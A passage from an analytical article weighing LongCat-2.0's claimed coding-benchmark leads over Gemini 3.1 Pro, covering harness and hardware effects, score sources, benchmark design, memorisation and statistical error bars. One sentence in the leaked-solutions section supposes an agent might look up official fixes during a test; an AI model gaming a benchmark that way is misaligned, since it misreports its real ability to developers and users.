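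The harness behind Gemini 3.1 Pro's 70.7 is slightly less certain than who measured it. The comparison published with version 2.1 lists 70.7 for Terminus-2 and 67.1 for Gemini CLI. But Google's model card gives the leaderboard's Terminus-2 result as 70.3, which makes Gemini CLI the better match for the leaderboard's 70.7. In either case, the Terminal-Bench team, not Google, measured the score in the spring of 2026. The suspicion that a developer chose favorable conditions for its own model therefore doesn't apply here, as it does to the 54.2 on SWE-bench Pro.

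The trouble is that the 70.7 has not held still. The leaderboard now has Gemini 3.1 Pro at 65.8 with Gemini CLI and 65.6 with Terminus-2. Both entries still carry the date 5 May, which suggests that the team rescored the old attempts instead of running new ones. Google has moved in the opposite direction. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), a model card from July, gives Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8 with Terminus-2. All of these are scores for one model on version 2.1:

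| Published by | Harness | Gemini 3.1 Pro | LongCat-2.0's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, comparison of versions | Gemini CLI | 67.1 | +3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench, comparison of versions | Terminus-2 | 70.7 | +0.1 |
| Terminal-Bench, earlier leaderboard | Gemini CLI | 70.7 | +0.1 |
| Google, May | Terminus-2 | 70.3 | +0.5 |
| Google, July | Terminus-2 | 73.8 | −3.0 |
| Terminal-Bench, later leaderboard | Gemini CLI | 65.8 | +5.0 |
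| Terminal-Bench, later leaderboard | Terminus-2 | 65.6 | +5.2 |

The choice of harness cannot explain this spread, because the four scores from the Terminus-2 harness differ by up to 8.2 points. Most of the table favours LongCat-2.0, but this support is weaker than it looks. The Terminal-Bench entries and Google's May figure all seem to come from the same few runs, and LongCat-2.0's score has been measured only once.

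Two of the other scores Meituan cites for this test are harder to trace. Its table lists GPT-5.5 at 73.8, which is 3.0 points above LongCat-2.0. The leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 at 78.0 with Terminus-2 and 83.2 with Codex, which would put it 7.2 or 12.4 points ahead. Meituan also lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 71.7, higher than both of the leaderboard's scores for that model. If these are errors, they don't both favor LongCat-2.0.

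### The effect of the harness

The leaderboard includes several models that the Terminal-Bench team ran with two harnesses, one from the model's developer and one of its own. The differences between the two are much larger than 0.1:

| Model | Developer's harness | Terminus-2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.2 (Codex) | 78.0 | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.9 (Claude Code) | 66.1 | 2.8 |
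| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.8 (Gemini CLI) | 73.9 | −8.1 |

Models usually score higher with their own developers' harnesses, but Gemini 3 Pro did far better with Terminus-2, so no standard correction would make scores from different harnesses comparable. Gemini 3 Pro, the predecessor of Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 73.9 on this leaderboard, higher than both LongCat-2.0 (70.8) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (70.7).

Harnesses may matter less than these pairs suggest. Merrill and colleagues found that, on average, the choice of harness affected scores less than the choice of model. The Terminal-Bench team also compared each model's usual harness with Terminus-2 on *Harbor-Index*, its set of 82 hard tasks drawn from 29 benchmarks. GPT-5.5, for example, solved 24.7% with Codex and 21.2% with Terminus-2, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Even a small effect, though, could change which of two models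 scores higher when they are 0.1 points apart.

### Time limits and machines

Much of the harness effect comes from speed. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of all failed attempts on version 2.1 ran out of time. Switching from Codex to Terminus-2 made GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini slower, but only slightly less able to do the work. Under the normal time limits, the switch lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 20 points, but most of that gap disappeared when the team allowed up to 32 times as long. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

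Scores also depend on the machine running the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the machines with the most and the fewest resources. Z.ai saw Claude Opus 4.5's score shift by 5.5 points when it repaired the environments but left the instructions unchanged. For version 4.0 of the test, the Terminal-Bench maintainers reset the limits on time, processors and memory. They first ran the tasks with ample resources and then looked for limits that would not affect the results.

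Under a fixed time limit, a model's score also depends on the speed of the servers running it, because the agent has to wait for every token. This may be especially important for open-weight models. On Harbor-Index, they ran out of time on 31 to 46% of their attempts, against about 11% for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took no more steps than the others, but each step took longer. The team reached the open-weight models through OpenRouter and the others through their developers' own services, so some of the delay may come from the hosting companies. LongCat-2.0 was not among the models tested. If it behaves like the open-weight models that were, its score would depend heavily on whether it ran on Meituan's own servers or on a slower public service.

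### What is known about LongCat-2.0's 70.8

Meituan disclosed no more about the 70.8 than about its SWE-bench Pro score. Its model card also omits the time limit and the machine used, which can greatly affect scores on this test. Nugraha notes that Meituan published no paper on LongCat-2.0, only the launch post.

LongCat-2.0's 70.8% is consistent with both 315 successes in 445 attempts and a single pass with 63 of the 89 tasks solved, so the score alone isn't enough to determine how many attempts Meituan made. In a single pass, each task is worth 1.1 points, so one more failure would have lowered the score to 69.7% and put Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead in Meituan's table.

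The official Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, where the Terminal-Bench team checks the results, has no entry for LongCat-2.0. The model does have an entry on a separate leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the model-sharing site that hosts its model card. A box at the bottom of the model card page links the 70.8 to that leaderboard but does not show who submitted the score. Since the score matches Meituan's figure to the decimal, it is almost certainly the same measurement and not an independent one.

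Meituan cited Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on this test instead of measuring it, and cost is unlikely to be the reason. According to the official leaderboard, five attempts at each of the 89 tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $236 with Gemini CLI and $230 with Terminus-2.

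## SWE-bench Multilingual: 77.3 against 76.9

SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks, so LongCat-2.0's lead of 0.4 points is just over one task. Its 77.3% corresponds to 232 solved tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 76.9% is almost certainly an average of several runs, because solving 230 tasks would give 76.7% and solving 231 would give 77.0%. Google does not seem to have made those runs. The score most likely comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor of both Google and Meituan.

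### What the test adds to Python

The original SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified contain only Python projects, so developers built harnesses for Python. According to SWE-bench's documentation for the multilingual test, many open-source harnesses had hard-coded Python support. Some began every repair by using a parser, which breaks code into its grammatical parts, to find the functions involved.

SWE-bench Multilingual covers nine other languages: C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby and Rust. Kabir Khandpur developed it with the SWE-bench team, which introduced it in *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about producing training data for coding agents. The documentation lists 300 tasks from 42 projects, but its table includes only 41 projects, which account for all 300 tasks.

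Khandpur started from lists of the most popular projects on GitHub and kept those that used English and had plenty of reported problems. About 30% then dropped out because they would not build on a local machine, or took too long to build or test. From the rest, Khandpur paired reports of problems with the code changes that had fixed them, and rejected a pair if:

- the report was too vague;
- the change dealt with several problems at once;
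- the change took a different approach from the one the report proposed;
- the tests would reject valid solutions, for example by requiring a particular error message.

OpenAI later found faults of this last kind in SWE-bench Verified.

As a final check, Khandpur ran each task's new tests and discarded the task if they already passed on the old code or if the official fix didn't make them pass. An agent gets the problem report and the old code, but not the lists of requirements and function names that SWE-bench Pro supplies. According to EvalScope's guide to running the test, *SWE-bench_Multilingual_Agentic*, each task has its own container, and the harness collects the edits from it when the agent finishes. Grading uses fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, as on SWE-bench Pro.

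The repairs are much smaller than SWE-bench Pro's. The median official fix changes 10 lines, so about half of these tasks would be too short for SWE-bench Pro. The median task has one fail-to-pass test. Test coverage of the rest of the program varies widely. The median task from Babel, a JavaScript tool, has 105 pass-to-pass tests, while the median task from the web server Caddy has none. In at least half of the 14 Caddy tasks, an agent could break another part of the program without losing credit.

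### The bill-splitting repair in Rust

Suppose the bill-splitting program from the first section were written in Rust instead of Python, and the agent again had to give the leftover cents to the first diners on the list.

In Python, the agent could write `total % diners` to get the number of leftover cents and run the tests at once. A compiler must first translate Rust code into machine code, and it stops if it finds certain kinds of error. If the program stores the bill as one type of whole number (`u32`) and the number of diners as another (`usize`), the compiler rejects `total % diners`. The agent has to read the error message and convert one of the two, for example with `total % diners as u32`. The compiler may then report that the list of shares is read-only, and the agent has to mark it as changeable before adding the extra cents.

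A Rust program must compile before its tests can run, so a type error in the new lines would fail every test, including those for parts the agent never touched. The same mistake in Python would usually break only the tests that run the faulty line. But the Rust compiler points to the exact line and often suggests a fix, so an agent that compiles its work gets help that an agent working in Python does not.

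Tests for a command-line program in C often run the compiled program. An agent that edits the source code without rebuilding the program will therefore test the old version, and may discard a correct fix because the bug still seems to be there.

### Where the 76.9 comes from

Meituan attributes its starred scores to official reports, but Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro has no score for SWE-bench Multilingual.

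The earliest known source of the 76.9 figure is Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. The announcement includes results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rather than the May 2026 version, 2.1, so it almost certainly came out well before LongCat-2.0. The *Kimi K2.6* model card has the same table.

The 76.9 has an asterisk in both companies' tables, but in Moonshot's it means that Moonshot measured the score itself because it could not find a public one. This is further evidence that Google had not published a figure. Meituan may have copied the number from Moonshot or from a later table that repeated it. It did not copy Moonshot's whole table, because the two companies list different SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.6.

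Moonshot described its conditions in some detail. It used its own harness, adapted from SWE-agent, with six tools: one to run commands, four to view and edit files, and one to submit the result. Each coding score is an average over 10 runs, which explains why 76.9% is not a whole number of tasks. Meituan disclosed much less about its 77.3:

| Condition | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 76.9 | LongCat-2.0: 77.3 |
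|---|---|---|
| Tester | Moonshot, most likely | Meituan |
| Harness | Moonshot's, adapted from SWE-agent | "Unified", not named |
| Runs | Average of 10 | Not in the model card |
| Thinking | High | Off, according to Tabbit |
| Changes to tasks | None mentioned | Possibly some corrected |

The last entry for LongCat-2.0 refers to the note Nugraha quotes about corrected tasks. If corrections turned two of LongCat-2.0's failures into passes, its score without them would have been 230 of 300, or 76.7%, which is below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 76.9%.

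Moonshot, a competitor, measured Gemini's score in a harness it had built for its own model, so Gemini 3.1 Pro might do better in another harness. There is no sign that Moonshot tried to hold the score down, though. It published a result that put Gemini slightly ahead of its own Kimi K2.6, which scored 76.7%.

On this test too, another developer has disclosed more than Meituan. The model card for *KAT Coder V2.5 Dev*, another coding model, gives the exact version of Claude Code, the sampling settings, the context length and the number of runs, which was one per model. Its developers also ran every model in their table themselves instead of copying scores.

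On launch day, DoNews compared LongCat-2.0's 77.3 with Claude Opus 4.6's 77.8 and described the two as being on the same level. It did not mention Gemini's 76.9. By that standard, LongCat-2.0 and Gemini are also level, since the gap between them is 0.4 points rather than 0.5.

### Results by language

Neither Meituan nor Moonshot has published its results by language, so nobody outside can tell whether LongCat-2.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the same kinds of task. The benchmark's documentation does give a breakdown for an older model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Khandpur ran in SWE-agent with a limit of $2.50:

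| Language | Tasks | Solved | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 43 | 25 | 58.1% |
| Java | 43 | 23 | 53.5% |
| PHP | 43 | 21 | 48.8% |
| Ruby | 44 | 19 | 43.2% |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 43 | 15 | 34.9% |
| Go | 42 | 13 | 31.0% |
| C and C++ | 42 | 12 | 28.6% |
| All | 300 | 128 | 42.7% |

The model did twice as well in Rust as in C and C++, and the overall score of 42.7% doesn't reflect its performance in either. Two models with identical overall scores could also differ by language. Suppose both solve 167 of the 215 tasks outside Rust and Go. One then solves 40 of the 43 Rust tasks and 25 of the 42 Go tasks, while the other solves 30 in Rust and 35 in Go. Both solve 232 tasks in total and score 77.3%, but the first resolves 93% of the Rust tasks and 60% of the Go tasks, and the second resolves 70% and 83%. A company with a large Go codebase should choose the second, but it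 couldn't tell that from the published score.

The languages themselves may not cause these differences. Khandpur considered whether the Rust tasks might be easier, but their official fixes are longer on average than those in other languages. The choice of projects also matters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 2 of the 14 Caddy tasks, which make up a third of the Go set. Without Caddy, its rate in Go rises from 31% to 39%. In PHP, it solved 9 of 13 tasks from the web framework Laravel and 2 of 10 from Carbon, a library for dates and times.

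C++ is the extreme case, with only 12 tasks on SWE-bench's *multilingual leaderboard* compared with 30 for C. Eleven of those 12 come from a single text-formatting library, so an overall score on this test is almost no help in judging how well a model handles C++.

Newer models show a similar pattern on a different test. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 60 tasks in each of five languages. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28.9% in Rust, 26.7% in JavaScript and 15.0% in Go, the same order as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results. With so few tasks, the estimates are rough, and the 95% confidence intervals for Rust (18 to 39%) and Go (7 to 23%) overlap. Go was hard for all seven models compared, which scored between 9.4% and 17.2%.

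The gap between models' scores on Python and on other languages has narrowed a lot since 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 63% on SWE-bench Verified and 43% on SWE-bench Multilingual. Kimi K2.6 scored 80.2% and 76.7% when Moonshot ran both tests in the same harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap is about as small, at 80.6% and 76.9%, though a different company measured each score. The gap may have narrowed partly because faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified limit the best models' scores.

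By November 2026, agents were also doing well in languages that SWE-bench Multilingual leaves out. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) tests agents on 202 tasks from 129 projects in 13 less common languages. An automated process first repaired faulty task descriptions and tests. The best of nine set-ups solved 81.5% of the tasks on a single attempt and 89.1% at least once in three attempts.

### Leaked solutions

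All 300 official fixes were on GitHub, in some of its most popular projects, before the benchmark existed. Training data drawn from public code probably includes many of the repaired files, and perhaps the discussions that led to the repairs. The benchmark also uses the same collection method as the original SWE-bench. The Verified tasks come from that original set, and OpenAI found that models could partly reproduce them from memory.

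Khandpur's results allow a rough check for memorization, because they are also broken down by the year of each task. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had relied on remembered solutions, it should have done best on old tasks, which had been public the longest. It did not:

| Year | Tasks | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 or earlier | 38 | 42.1% |
| 2022 | 54 | 44.4% |
| 2023 | 75 | 36.0% |
| 2024 | 117 | 46.2% |
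| 2025 | 16 | 43.8% |

This is weak evidence, because only 16 tasks date from 2025 and the older tasks may be harder for other reasons. Splitting the results by year also can't reveal much about the two models in Meituan's table, because every task is old enough to have leaked. The benchmark came out in spring 2025, almost a year before Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than a year before LongCat-2.0, so the tasks and their solutions were available as a ready-made set while both companies were developing their models.

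As on SWE-bench Pro, an agent may also look up a solution during the test, and neither Moonshot's notes nor Meituan's model card mentions blocking this. There is no evidence that either model did this, but two copied solutions would be enough to explain the lead.

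## Whether the three leads are larger than chance

Even if LongCat-2.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were equally good at programming, one would score higher on almost any test. Chance could easily produce LongCat-2.0's leads on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-bench Multilingual. It would produce a gap as large as the one on SWE-bench Pro only about one time in 25.

### The standard error of a score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks. A model's score on the sample may differ from the score it would get on the whole pool, and the standard error is the typical size of this difference.

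Let *p* be the share of the pool that the model would solve, and *n* the number of tasks in the benchmark. Count a solved task as 1 and an unsolved one as 0, so that the average is *p*. A solved task is 1 − *p* above the average, which happens with probability *p*, and an unsolved task is *p* below it, with probability 1 − *p*. The variance, or average squared distance from the average, is therefore

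*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

Averaging over *n* independent tasks divides the variance by *n*, and the standard error (SE) is the square root of the result:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The true *p* is unknown, so the calculation uses the measured score instead. For LongCat-2.0 on SWE-bench Pro, the standard error is √(0.595 × 0.405/731) = 0.0182, or 1.82 points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it is 1.84 points.

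Both scores can be off, so the lead is less certain than either of them. If the two errors are independent, their variances add up:

SE of the lead = √(SE₁² + SE₂²),

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two models' scores. For SWE-bench Pro this gives √(1.82² + 1.84²) = 2.59 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured lead. Over many experiments, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true lead.

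| Test | Tasks | Value of one task | Lead | Lead in tasks | SE of the lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 0.14 | 5.3 | 39 | 2.59 | 0.2 to 10.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 1.12 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.82 | −13.3 to 13.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.43 | −6.3 to 7.1 |

The SWE-bench Pro interval only just excludes zero. The other two are centred almost exactly on zero and are wide enough that either model could have a substantial lead. The Terminal-Bench interval may be too narrow, because this method usually understates uncertainty on tests with fewer than a few hundred tasks (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025).

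Deng and colleagues calculate the margins on their SWE-bench Pro leaderboard in the same way, which gives about 3.6 points either side for scores like these. They rank one model above another only if the two intervals don't overlap. LongCat-2.0 (55.9 to 63.1) would therefore not rank above Gemini 3.1 Pro (50.6 to 57.8). This rule is stricter than testing whether an interval for the lead itself excludes zero, because both scores are unlikely to be wrong by their full margins in opposite directions.

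### What repeated attempts reduce

Chance affects a score through both the tasks the benchmark happens to contain and how the model acts on them in a given run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measures these two effects separately. The formula above covers both when the model makes one attempt at each task.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified to measure how much scores vary between runs. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. On one task from the web framework Django, two runs of the same model produced identical text for 93 tokens, then one searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

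Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, two runs of each model are enough to detect a true difference of 5 points, but detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36 runs of each. By the same formula, detecting a difference of 0.4 points would take about 220 runs of each model, and 0.1 points about 3,500. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on a single machine-learning task. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker combination ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

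Repeated attempts don't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of tasks. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chances of solving different tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Variation between runs then accounts for two-thirds of the variance of a single-attempt score, and the choice of tasks accounts for the other third. With *K* attempts per task, the variance falls to (1 + 2/*K*)/3 of the single-attempt variance. That is 47% with five attempts, and it can't fall below 33% with any number of attempts. If Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks followed this pattern, the 0.1-point lead would still have a margin of error of nearly 8 points either way, even with unlimited attempts by both models.

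The Terminal-Bench leaderboard listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 70.7 with a much smaller margin, ±2.9 points. Wang criticises the benchmark's published intervals for counting only the variation between runs, and that variation alone would produce a margin of about ±2.9. This margin helps predict the score on a second test with the same 89 tasks, but it is too narrow for a claim about command-line work in general.

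### Comparing the models task by task

The calculation so far uses only total scores. A paired comparison uses both models' results on each task. Tasks that both models solve, or that neither does, don't show which is better, so the comparison counts only the tasks that one model solves and the other doesn't. If the models were equally good, which one solved each of those tasks would be like the result of a coin toss.

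Suppose LongCat-2.0 alone solves *a* tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro alone solves *b*. The lead is *a* − *b* tasks, and Wang shows that its standard error is approximately √(*a* + *b*). The fewer the disagreements, the firmer the lead. In these three invented sets of results for SWE-bench Pro, LongCat-2.0 always solves 435 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro 396:

| Invented case | Both | Only LongCat-2.0 | Only Gemini 3.1 Pro | Neither | SE in tasks | 95% interval in points |
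|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong overlap | 375 | 60 | 21 | 275 | 9.0 | 2.9 to 7.7 |
| Moderate overlap | 327 | 108 | 69 | 227 | 13.3 | 1.7 to 8.9 |
| No more overlap than chance | 235 | 200 | 161 | 135 | 19.0 | 0.2 to 10.4 |

With strong overlap, the lead is 4.3 standard errors and almost certainly not luck. If the overlap is only what chance would produce, the lead is 2.05 standard errors, as in the calculation from total scores. The real results probably resemble the middle row, because Wang compared many pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score, which here is 1.8 points, or 13 tasks. The SWE-bench Pro lead is therefore probably stronger evidence of a real difference than the first table suggests.

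Pairing the results by task cannot show that a lead of one task is larger than chance. Even if LongCat-2.0 solved everything Gemini solved and one task more, the models would differ on only that task, and either model would be equally likely to win it by chance. With one run per model, a lead must be at least six tasks to meet the usual 5% standard, and six is enough only if the trailing model solved no task that the leader failed (2 × 0.5⁶ = 3.1%). Six tasks are 2.0 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and 6.7 on Terminal-Bench.

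The tasks also come in groups, which can make a lead weaker than it looks. SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks come from only 11 projects. If LongCat-2.0 gained all 39 of its extra tasks in one project and tied in the other ten, the result would say little about a twelfth. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tests a standard correction for this, which multiplies the standard error by

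√(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of tasks per project and ρ measures how alike a model's results are within a project. Qiu found a ρ of about 0.037 on SWE-bench Verified. With 66 tasks per project, as on SWE-bench Pro, the correction would widen the interval for the lead to between −4.1 and 14.7 points. That is probably too pessimistic, because two models that struggle with the same projects have errors that partly cancel. But the lead's interval starts so close to zero that even a weak project effect could matter.

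To settle this, someone would have to publish a table for each model with one row per task, listing the task's identifier, its project and the result of every attempt, along with the exact version of the tasks. Meituan's model card gives only totals. Such tables are not unusual, as Qiu found them for 135 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The analysis is easy, since *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free program that computes a paired test and an interval from such tables.

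### Errors that the intervals leave out

An interval shows how much a result might change if someone repeated the same experiment with different tasks and new runs. If one model had a better harness, it would keep that advantage in every repetition, and adding tasks would only measure the combined effect of model and harness more precisely. The same is true of unequal thinking settings and of tasks that Meituan corrected for only one model.

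An outside score for Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-bench Pro shows how large such errors can be. On the leaderboard that Deng and colleagues maintain at Scale AI, the model scores 46.1 ± 3.6 with the mini-swe-agent harness and thinking on. That is 8.1 points below Google's 54.2, a larger gap than the one between LongCat-2.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Meituan's table. The two intervals don't overlap, and the model and public task set are the same, so the difference almost certainly comes from test conditions rather than chance.

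Using Scale's figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro would increase LongCat-2.0's lead to 13.4 points, or about five standard errors, but the comparison would be no fairer, because nobody has published a LongCat-2.0 score from Scale's set-up. A small error in the other direction would undo the original result. If Meituan's corrections turned three of LongCat-2.0's failures into successes, the interval calculated from total scores would include zero once those three successes were removed. With the moderate overlap in the invented example, about 13 successes would have to be removed.

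### Two ties or three wins

Some researchers treat very small gaps as ties. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build web applications, calls a gap of 0.001 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 "within noise". Each model's score varied by about 0.025 between runs. But only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test, according to statsforevals, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*.

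LongCat-2.0's two small leads are better described as undecided than as ties. Calling them ties would stop readers from giving a 0.1-point gap the same weight as a 5.3-point one, but the word can be too strong. To show that two models are equal for practical purposes, a tester would fix in advance the largest difference that doesn't matter, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does in its own comparisons, and then check that the whole interval lies within it. With a limit of 2 points, neither test would come close to meeting this standard.

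LongCat-2.0's three leads may still be good evidence together, even if none is convincing alone, because they are all in the same direction. Each measured lead is also its test's best estimate of the difference between the models. If price and everything else were equal, these scores would give a developer no reason to choose Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The three leads together are weak evidence that one model is better. If the models were equal and each test were a coin toss, one of them would win all three a quarter of the time. Counting wins also ignores their size. In an invented example from Miller, one model wins two of three tests, but only the other model's lead is larger than chance.

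Wang suggests combining tests in a way that takes the size of each lead into account, by dividing each lead by its standard error, adding the results, and dividing the sum by the square root of the number of tests. The three leads are 2.05, 0.01 and 0.12 standard errors, which gives a combined value of 1.26. This is below the usual threshold of 1.96 and below the 2.05 for SWE-bench Pro alone, so the two other wins weaken the overall case. Weighting every task equally, rather than every test, raises the value to 1.72. With the smaller standard errors that Wang found in paired comparisons, the value would be about 1.8 with equal weight per test and about 2.4 with equal weight per task, which is the only one of the two above 1.96.

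Singling out SWE-bench Pro as the one convincing result is also risky, because a large gap is more likely to appear by chance in one of three tests than in a single test. A common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 1.7%. The SWE-bench Pro lead has a p-value of about 4% when calculated from total scores, so it would not meet the corrected threshold. In a public ranking of nine models, Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

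The three wins are not independent either. Meituan ran LongCat-2.0 on all three tests, so one favourable setting could have raised all three scores. Meituan also chose which results to publish. With Google's July figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 2.1, LongCat-2.0 loses that test and wins the other two.

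## Other tests and other rivals in Meituan's table

Of the six models in Meituan's table, Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest score on four of the ten tests and the lowest on the other six, including all three coding tests. LongCat-2.0's coding leads over Gemini are therefore partly due to Gemini's low scores, since every other rival with a score on those tests also beat it.

The model card lists these scores for the seven tests outside coding, with asterisks again marking cited ones:

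| Test | What the model has to do | LongCat-2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTE | Carry out general agent tasks | 73.2 | 70.3 | +2.9 |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 79.9 | 85.9* | −6.0 |
| RWSearch | Answer questions by searching | 78.8 | 76.3 | +2.5 |
| IFEval | Obey exact instructions about form | 90.0 | 96.1 | −6.1 |
| Writing Bench | Write many kinds of text | 83.8 | 83.7 | +0.1 |
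| IMO-AnswerBench | Solve olympiad mathematics problems | 81.8 | 90.0 | −8.2 |
| GPQA-diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 88.9 | 94.3* | −5.4 |

LongCat-2.0 beats Gemini 3.1 Pro in six of the table's ten rows, by at most 5.3 points. Gemini wins the other four by more than that each time, and its average over all ten rows is higher, 79.8 against 78.4. An average of such different tests doesn't mean much, but it shows how much the result depends on which rows a reader looks at.

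### What the seven tests measure

BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025, has 1,266 questions with short answers that are very hard to find but easy to check. A question of this kind might ask for the title of a doctoral thesis whose author later ran a small-town museum and shared a surname with one of the examiners. An agent has to search repeatedly and rule out candidates, so its score depends on the search tools as well as the model. RWSearch also tests search.

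IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. GPQA-diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be difficult even for people with web access. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. It checks only the final answer, so a model gets full credit for a correct answer even if its reasoning is poor.

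In Writing Bench, a language model grades each text against criteria written for that request, and the score is the average grade instead of a percentage of tasks solved. A gap of 0.1 in that average is not worth interpreting.

FORTE is the hardest to assess. Meituan groups it with the general agent tests, but the model card doesn't describe its tasks.

### Tests that the competitors wrote

Outside coding, LongCat-2.0 leads by more than half a point only on FORTE and RWSearch, and Meituan appears to have written both tests. Nugraha quotes Meituan describing RWSearch as "an in-house objective benchmark". The model card marks RWSearch and FORTE, and no other test, with the same unexplained symbol, which suggests that FORTE is also Meituan's own.

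A company that writes a test can unintentionally favour its own model, for example by choosing the kinds of task it also trains on. Meituan had its own test, RWSearch, by January 2026, when *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) gave an earlier LongCat model's scores as 77.7 on RWSearch and 73.1 on BrowseComp. LongCat-2.0 scored 6.8 points higher than that model on BrowseComp but only 1.1 points higher on RWSearch. If Meituan had tuned LongCat-2.0 to RWSearch, the larger gain should have been on that test, though the company may have changed its test settings between the two models.

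The rivals' scores also give little reason to suspect that Meituan rigged the tests. LongCat-2.0 comes fourth of six on RWSearch, behind GPT-5.5 (85.3) and two Claude models, and ties for fourth on FORTE. A company rigging a test could have given its own model a much better result. The main problem is that outsiders can't check the tasks or the grading.

Similarly, Google researchers wrote two of the tests that Gemini wins, IFEval and IMO-AnswerBench. Both are public, so anyone can inspect them, but any developer can also train on them.

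### How firm Gemini's leads are

Meituan itself ran Gemini 3.1 Pro for five rows of the table, which makes them closer to a controlled comparison than the coding rows. LongCat-2.0 leads on three of them, by 2.9, 2.5 and 0.1 points. Gemini leads by 6.1 points on IFEval and 8.2 on IMO-AnswerBench. Those two leads are more credible than if Google had reported them, because Meituan had no motive to inflate a competitor's scores.

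They are also well outside chance. Calculated from total scores, as for the coding tests, Gemini's leads come to:

| Test | Tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 541 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| GPQA-diamond | 198 | 5.4 | 1.9 |

LongCat-2.0's strongest lead, on SWE-bench Pro, was 2.05 standard errors, and three of Gemini's four leads are statistically stronger than that. However, Gemini's BrowseComp and GPQA-diamond scores are cited, so the warnings about unequal conditions on the coding tests also apply to those two.

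In Meituan's table, IFEval is a poor guide to programming ability, even though a coding agent has to follow instructions exactly. The order of the six models on IFEval is almost the exact reverse of their order on SWE-bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 ranks first on SWE-bench Pro and last on IFEval, while Gemini ranks last on SWE-bench Pro and first on IFEval. The pattern may be an accident, since there are only six models and three come from one company, but it shows that Gemini's advantage in following instructions doesn't necessarily carry over to repairing code.

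Some of the scores Meituan measured for rivals look low. On IMO-AnswerBench, GPT-5.5 scored 79.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 75.3, both below LongCat-2.0 and more than 10 points below Gemini. Meituan also lists 75.3 for the older Claude Opus 4.6, a score it cited rather than measured. The match could be a coincidence or a copying error.

The thinking level might explain low scores like these, but Meituan doesn't disclose which level it used for rival models. lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a copy of Artificial Analysis's ranking as of 31 May, lists GPT-5.5 at 60 with the most reasoning, 51 with little and 41 with none. The same uncertainty applies to the Gemini scores that Meituan measured itself, including the two that LongCat-2.0 beats by 2.5 and 2.9 points.

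### GPT-5.5 and the Claude models on coding

Every score for a rival in the coding rows is a cited one:

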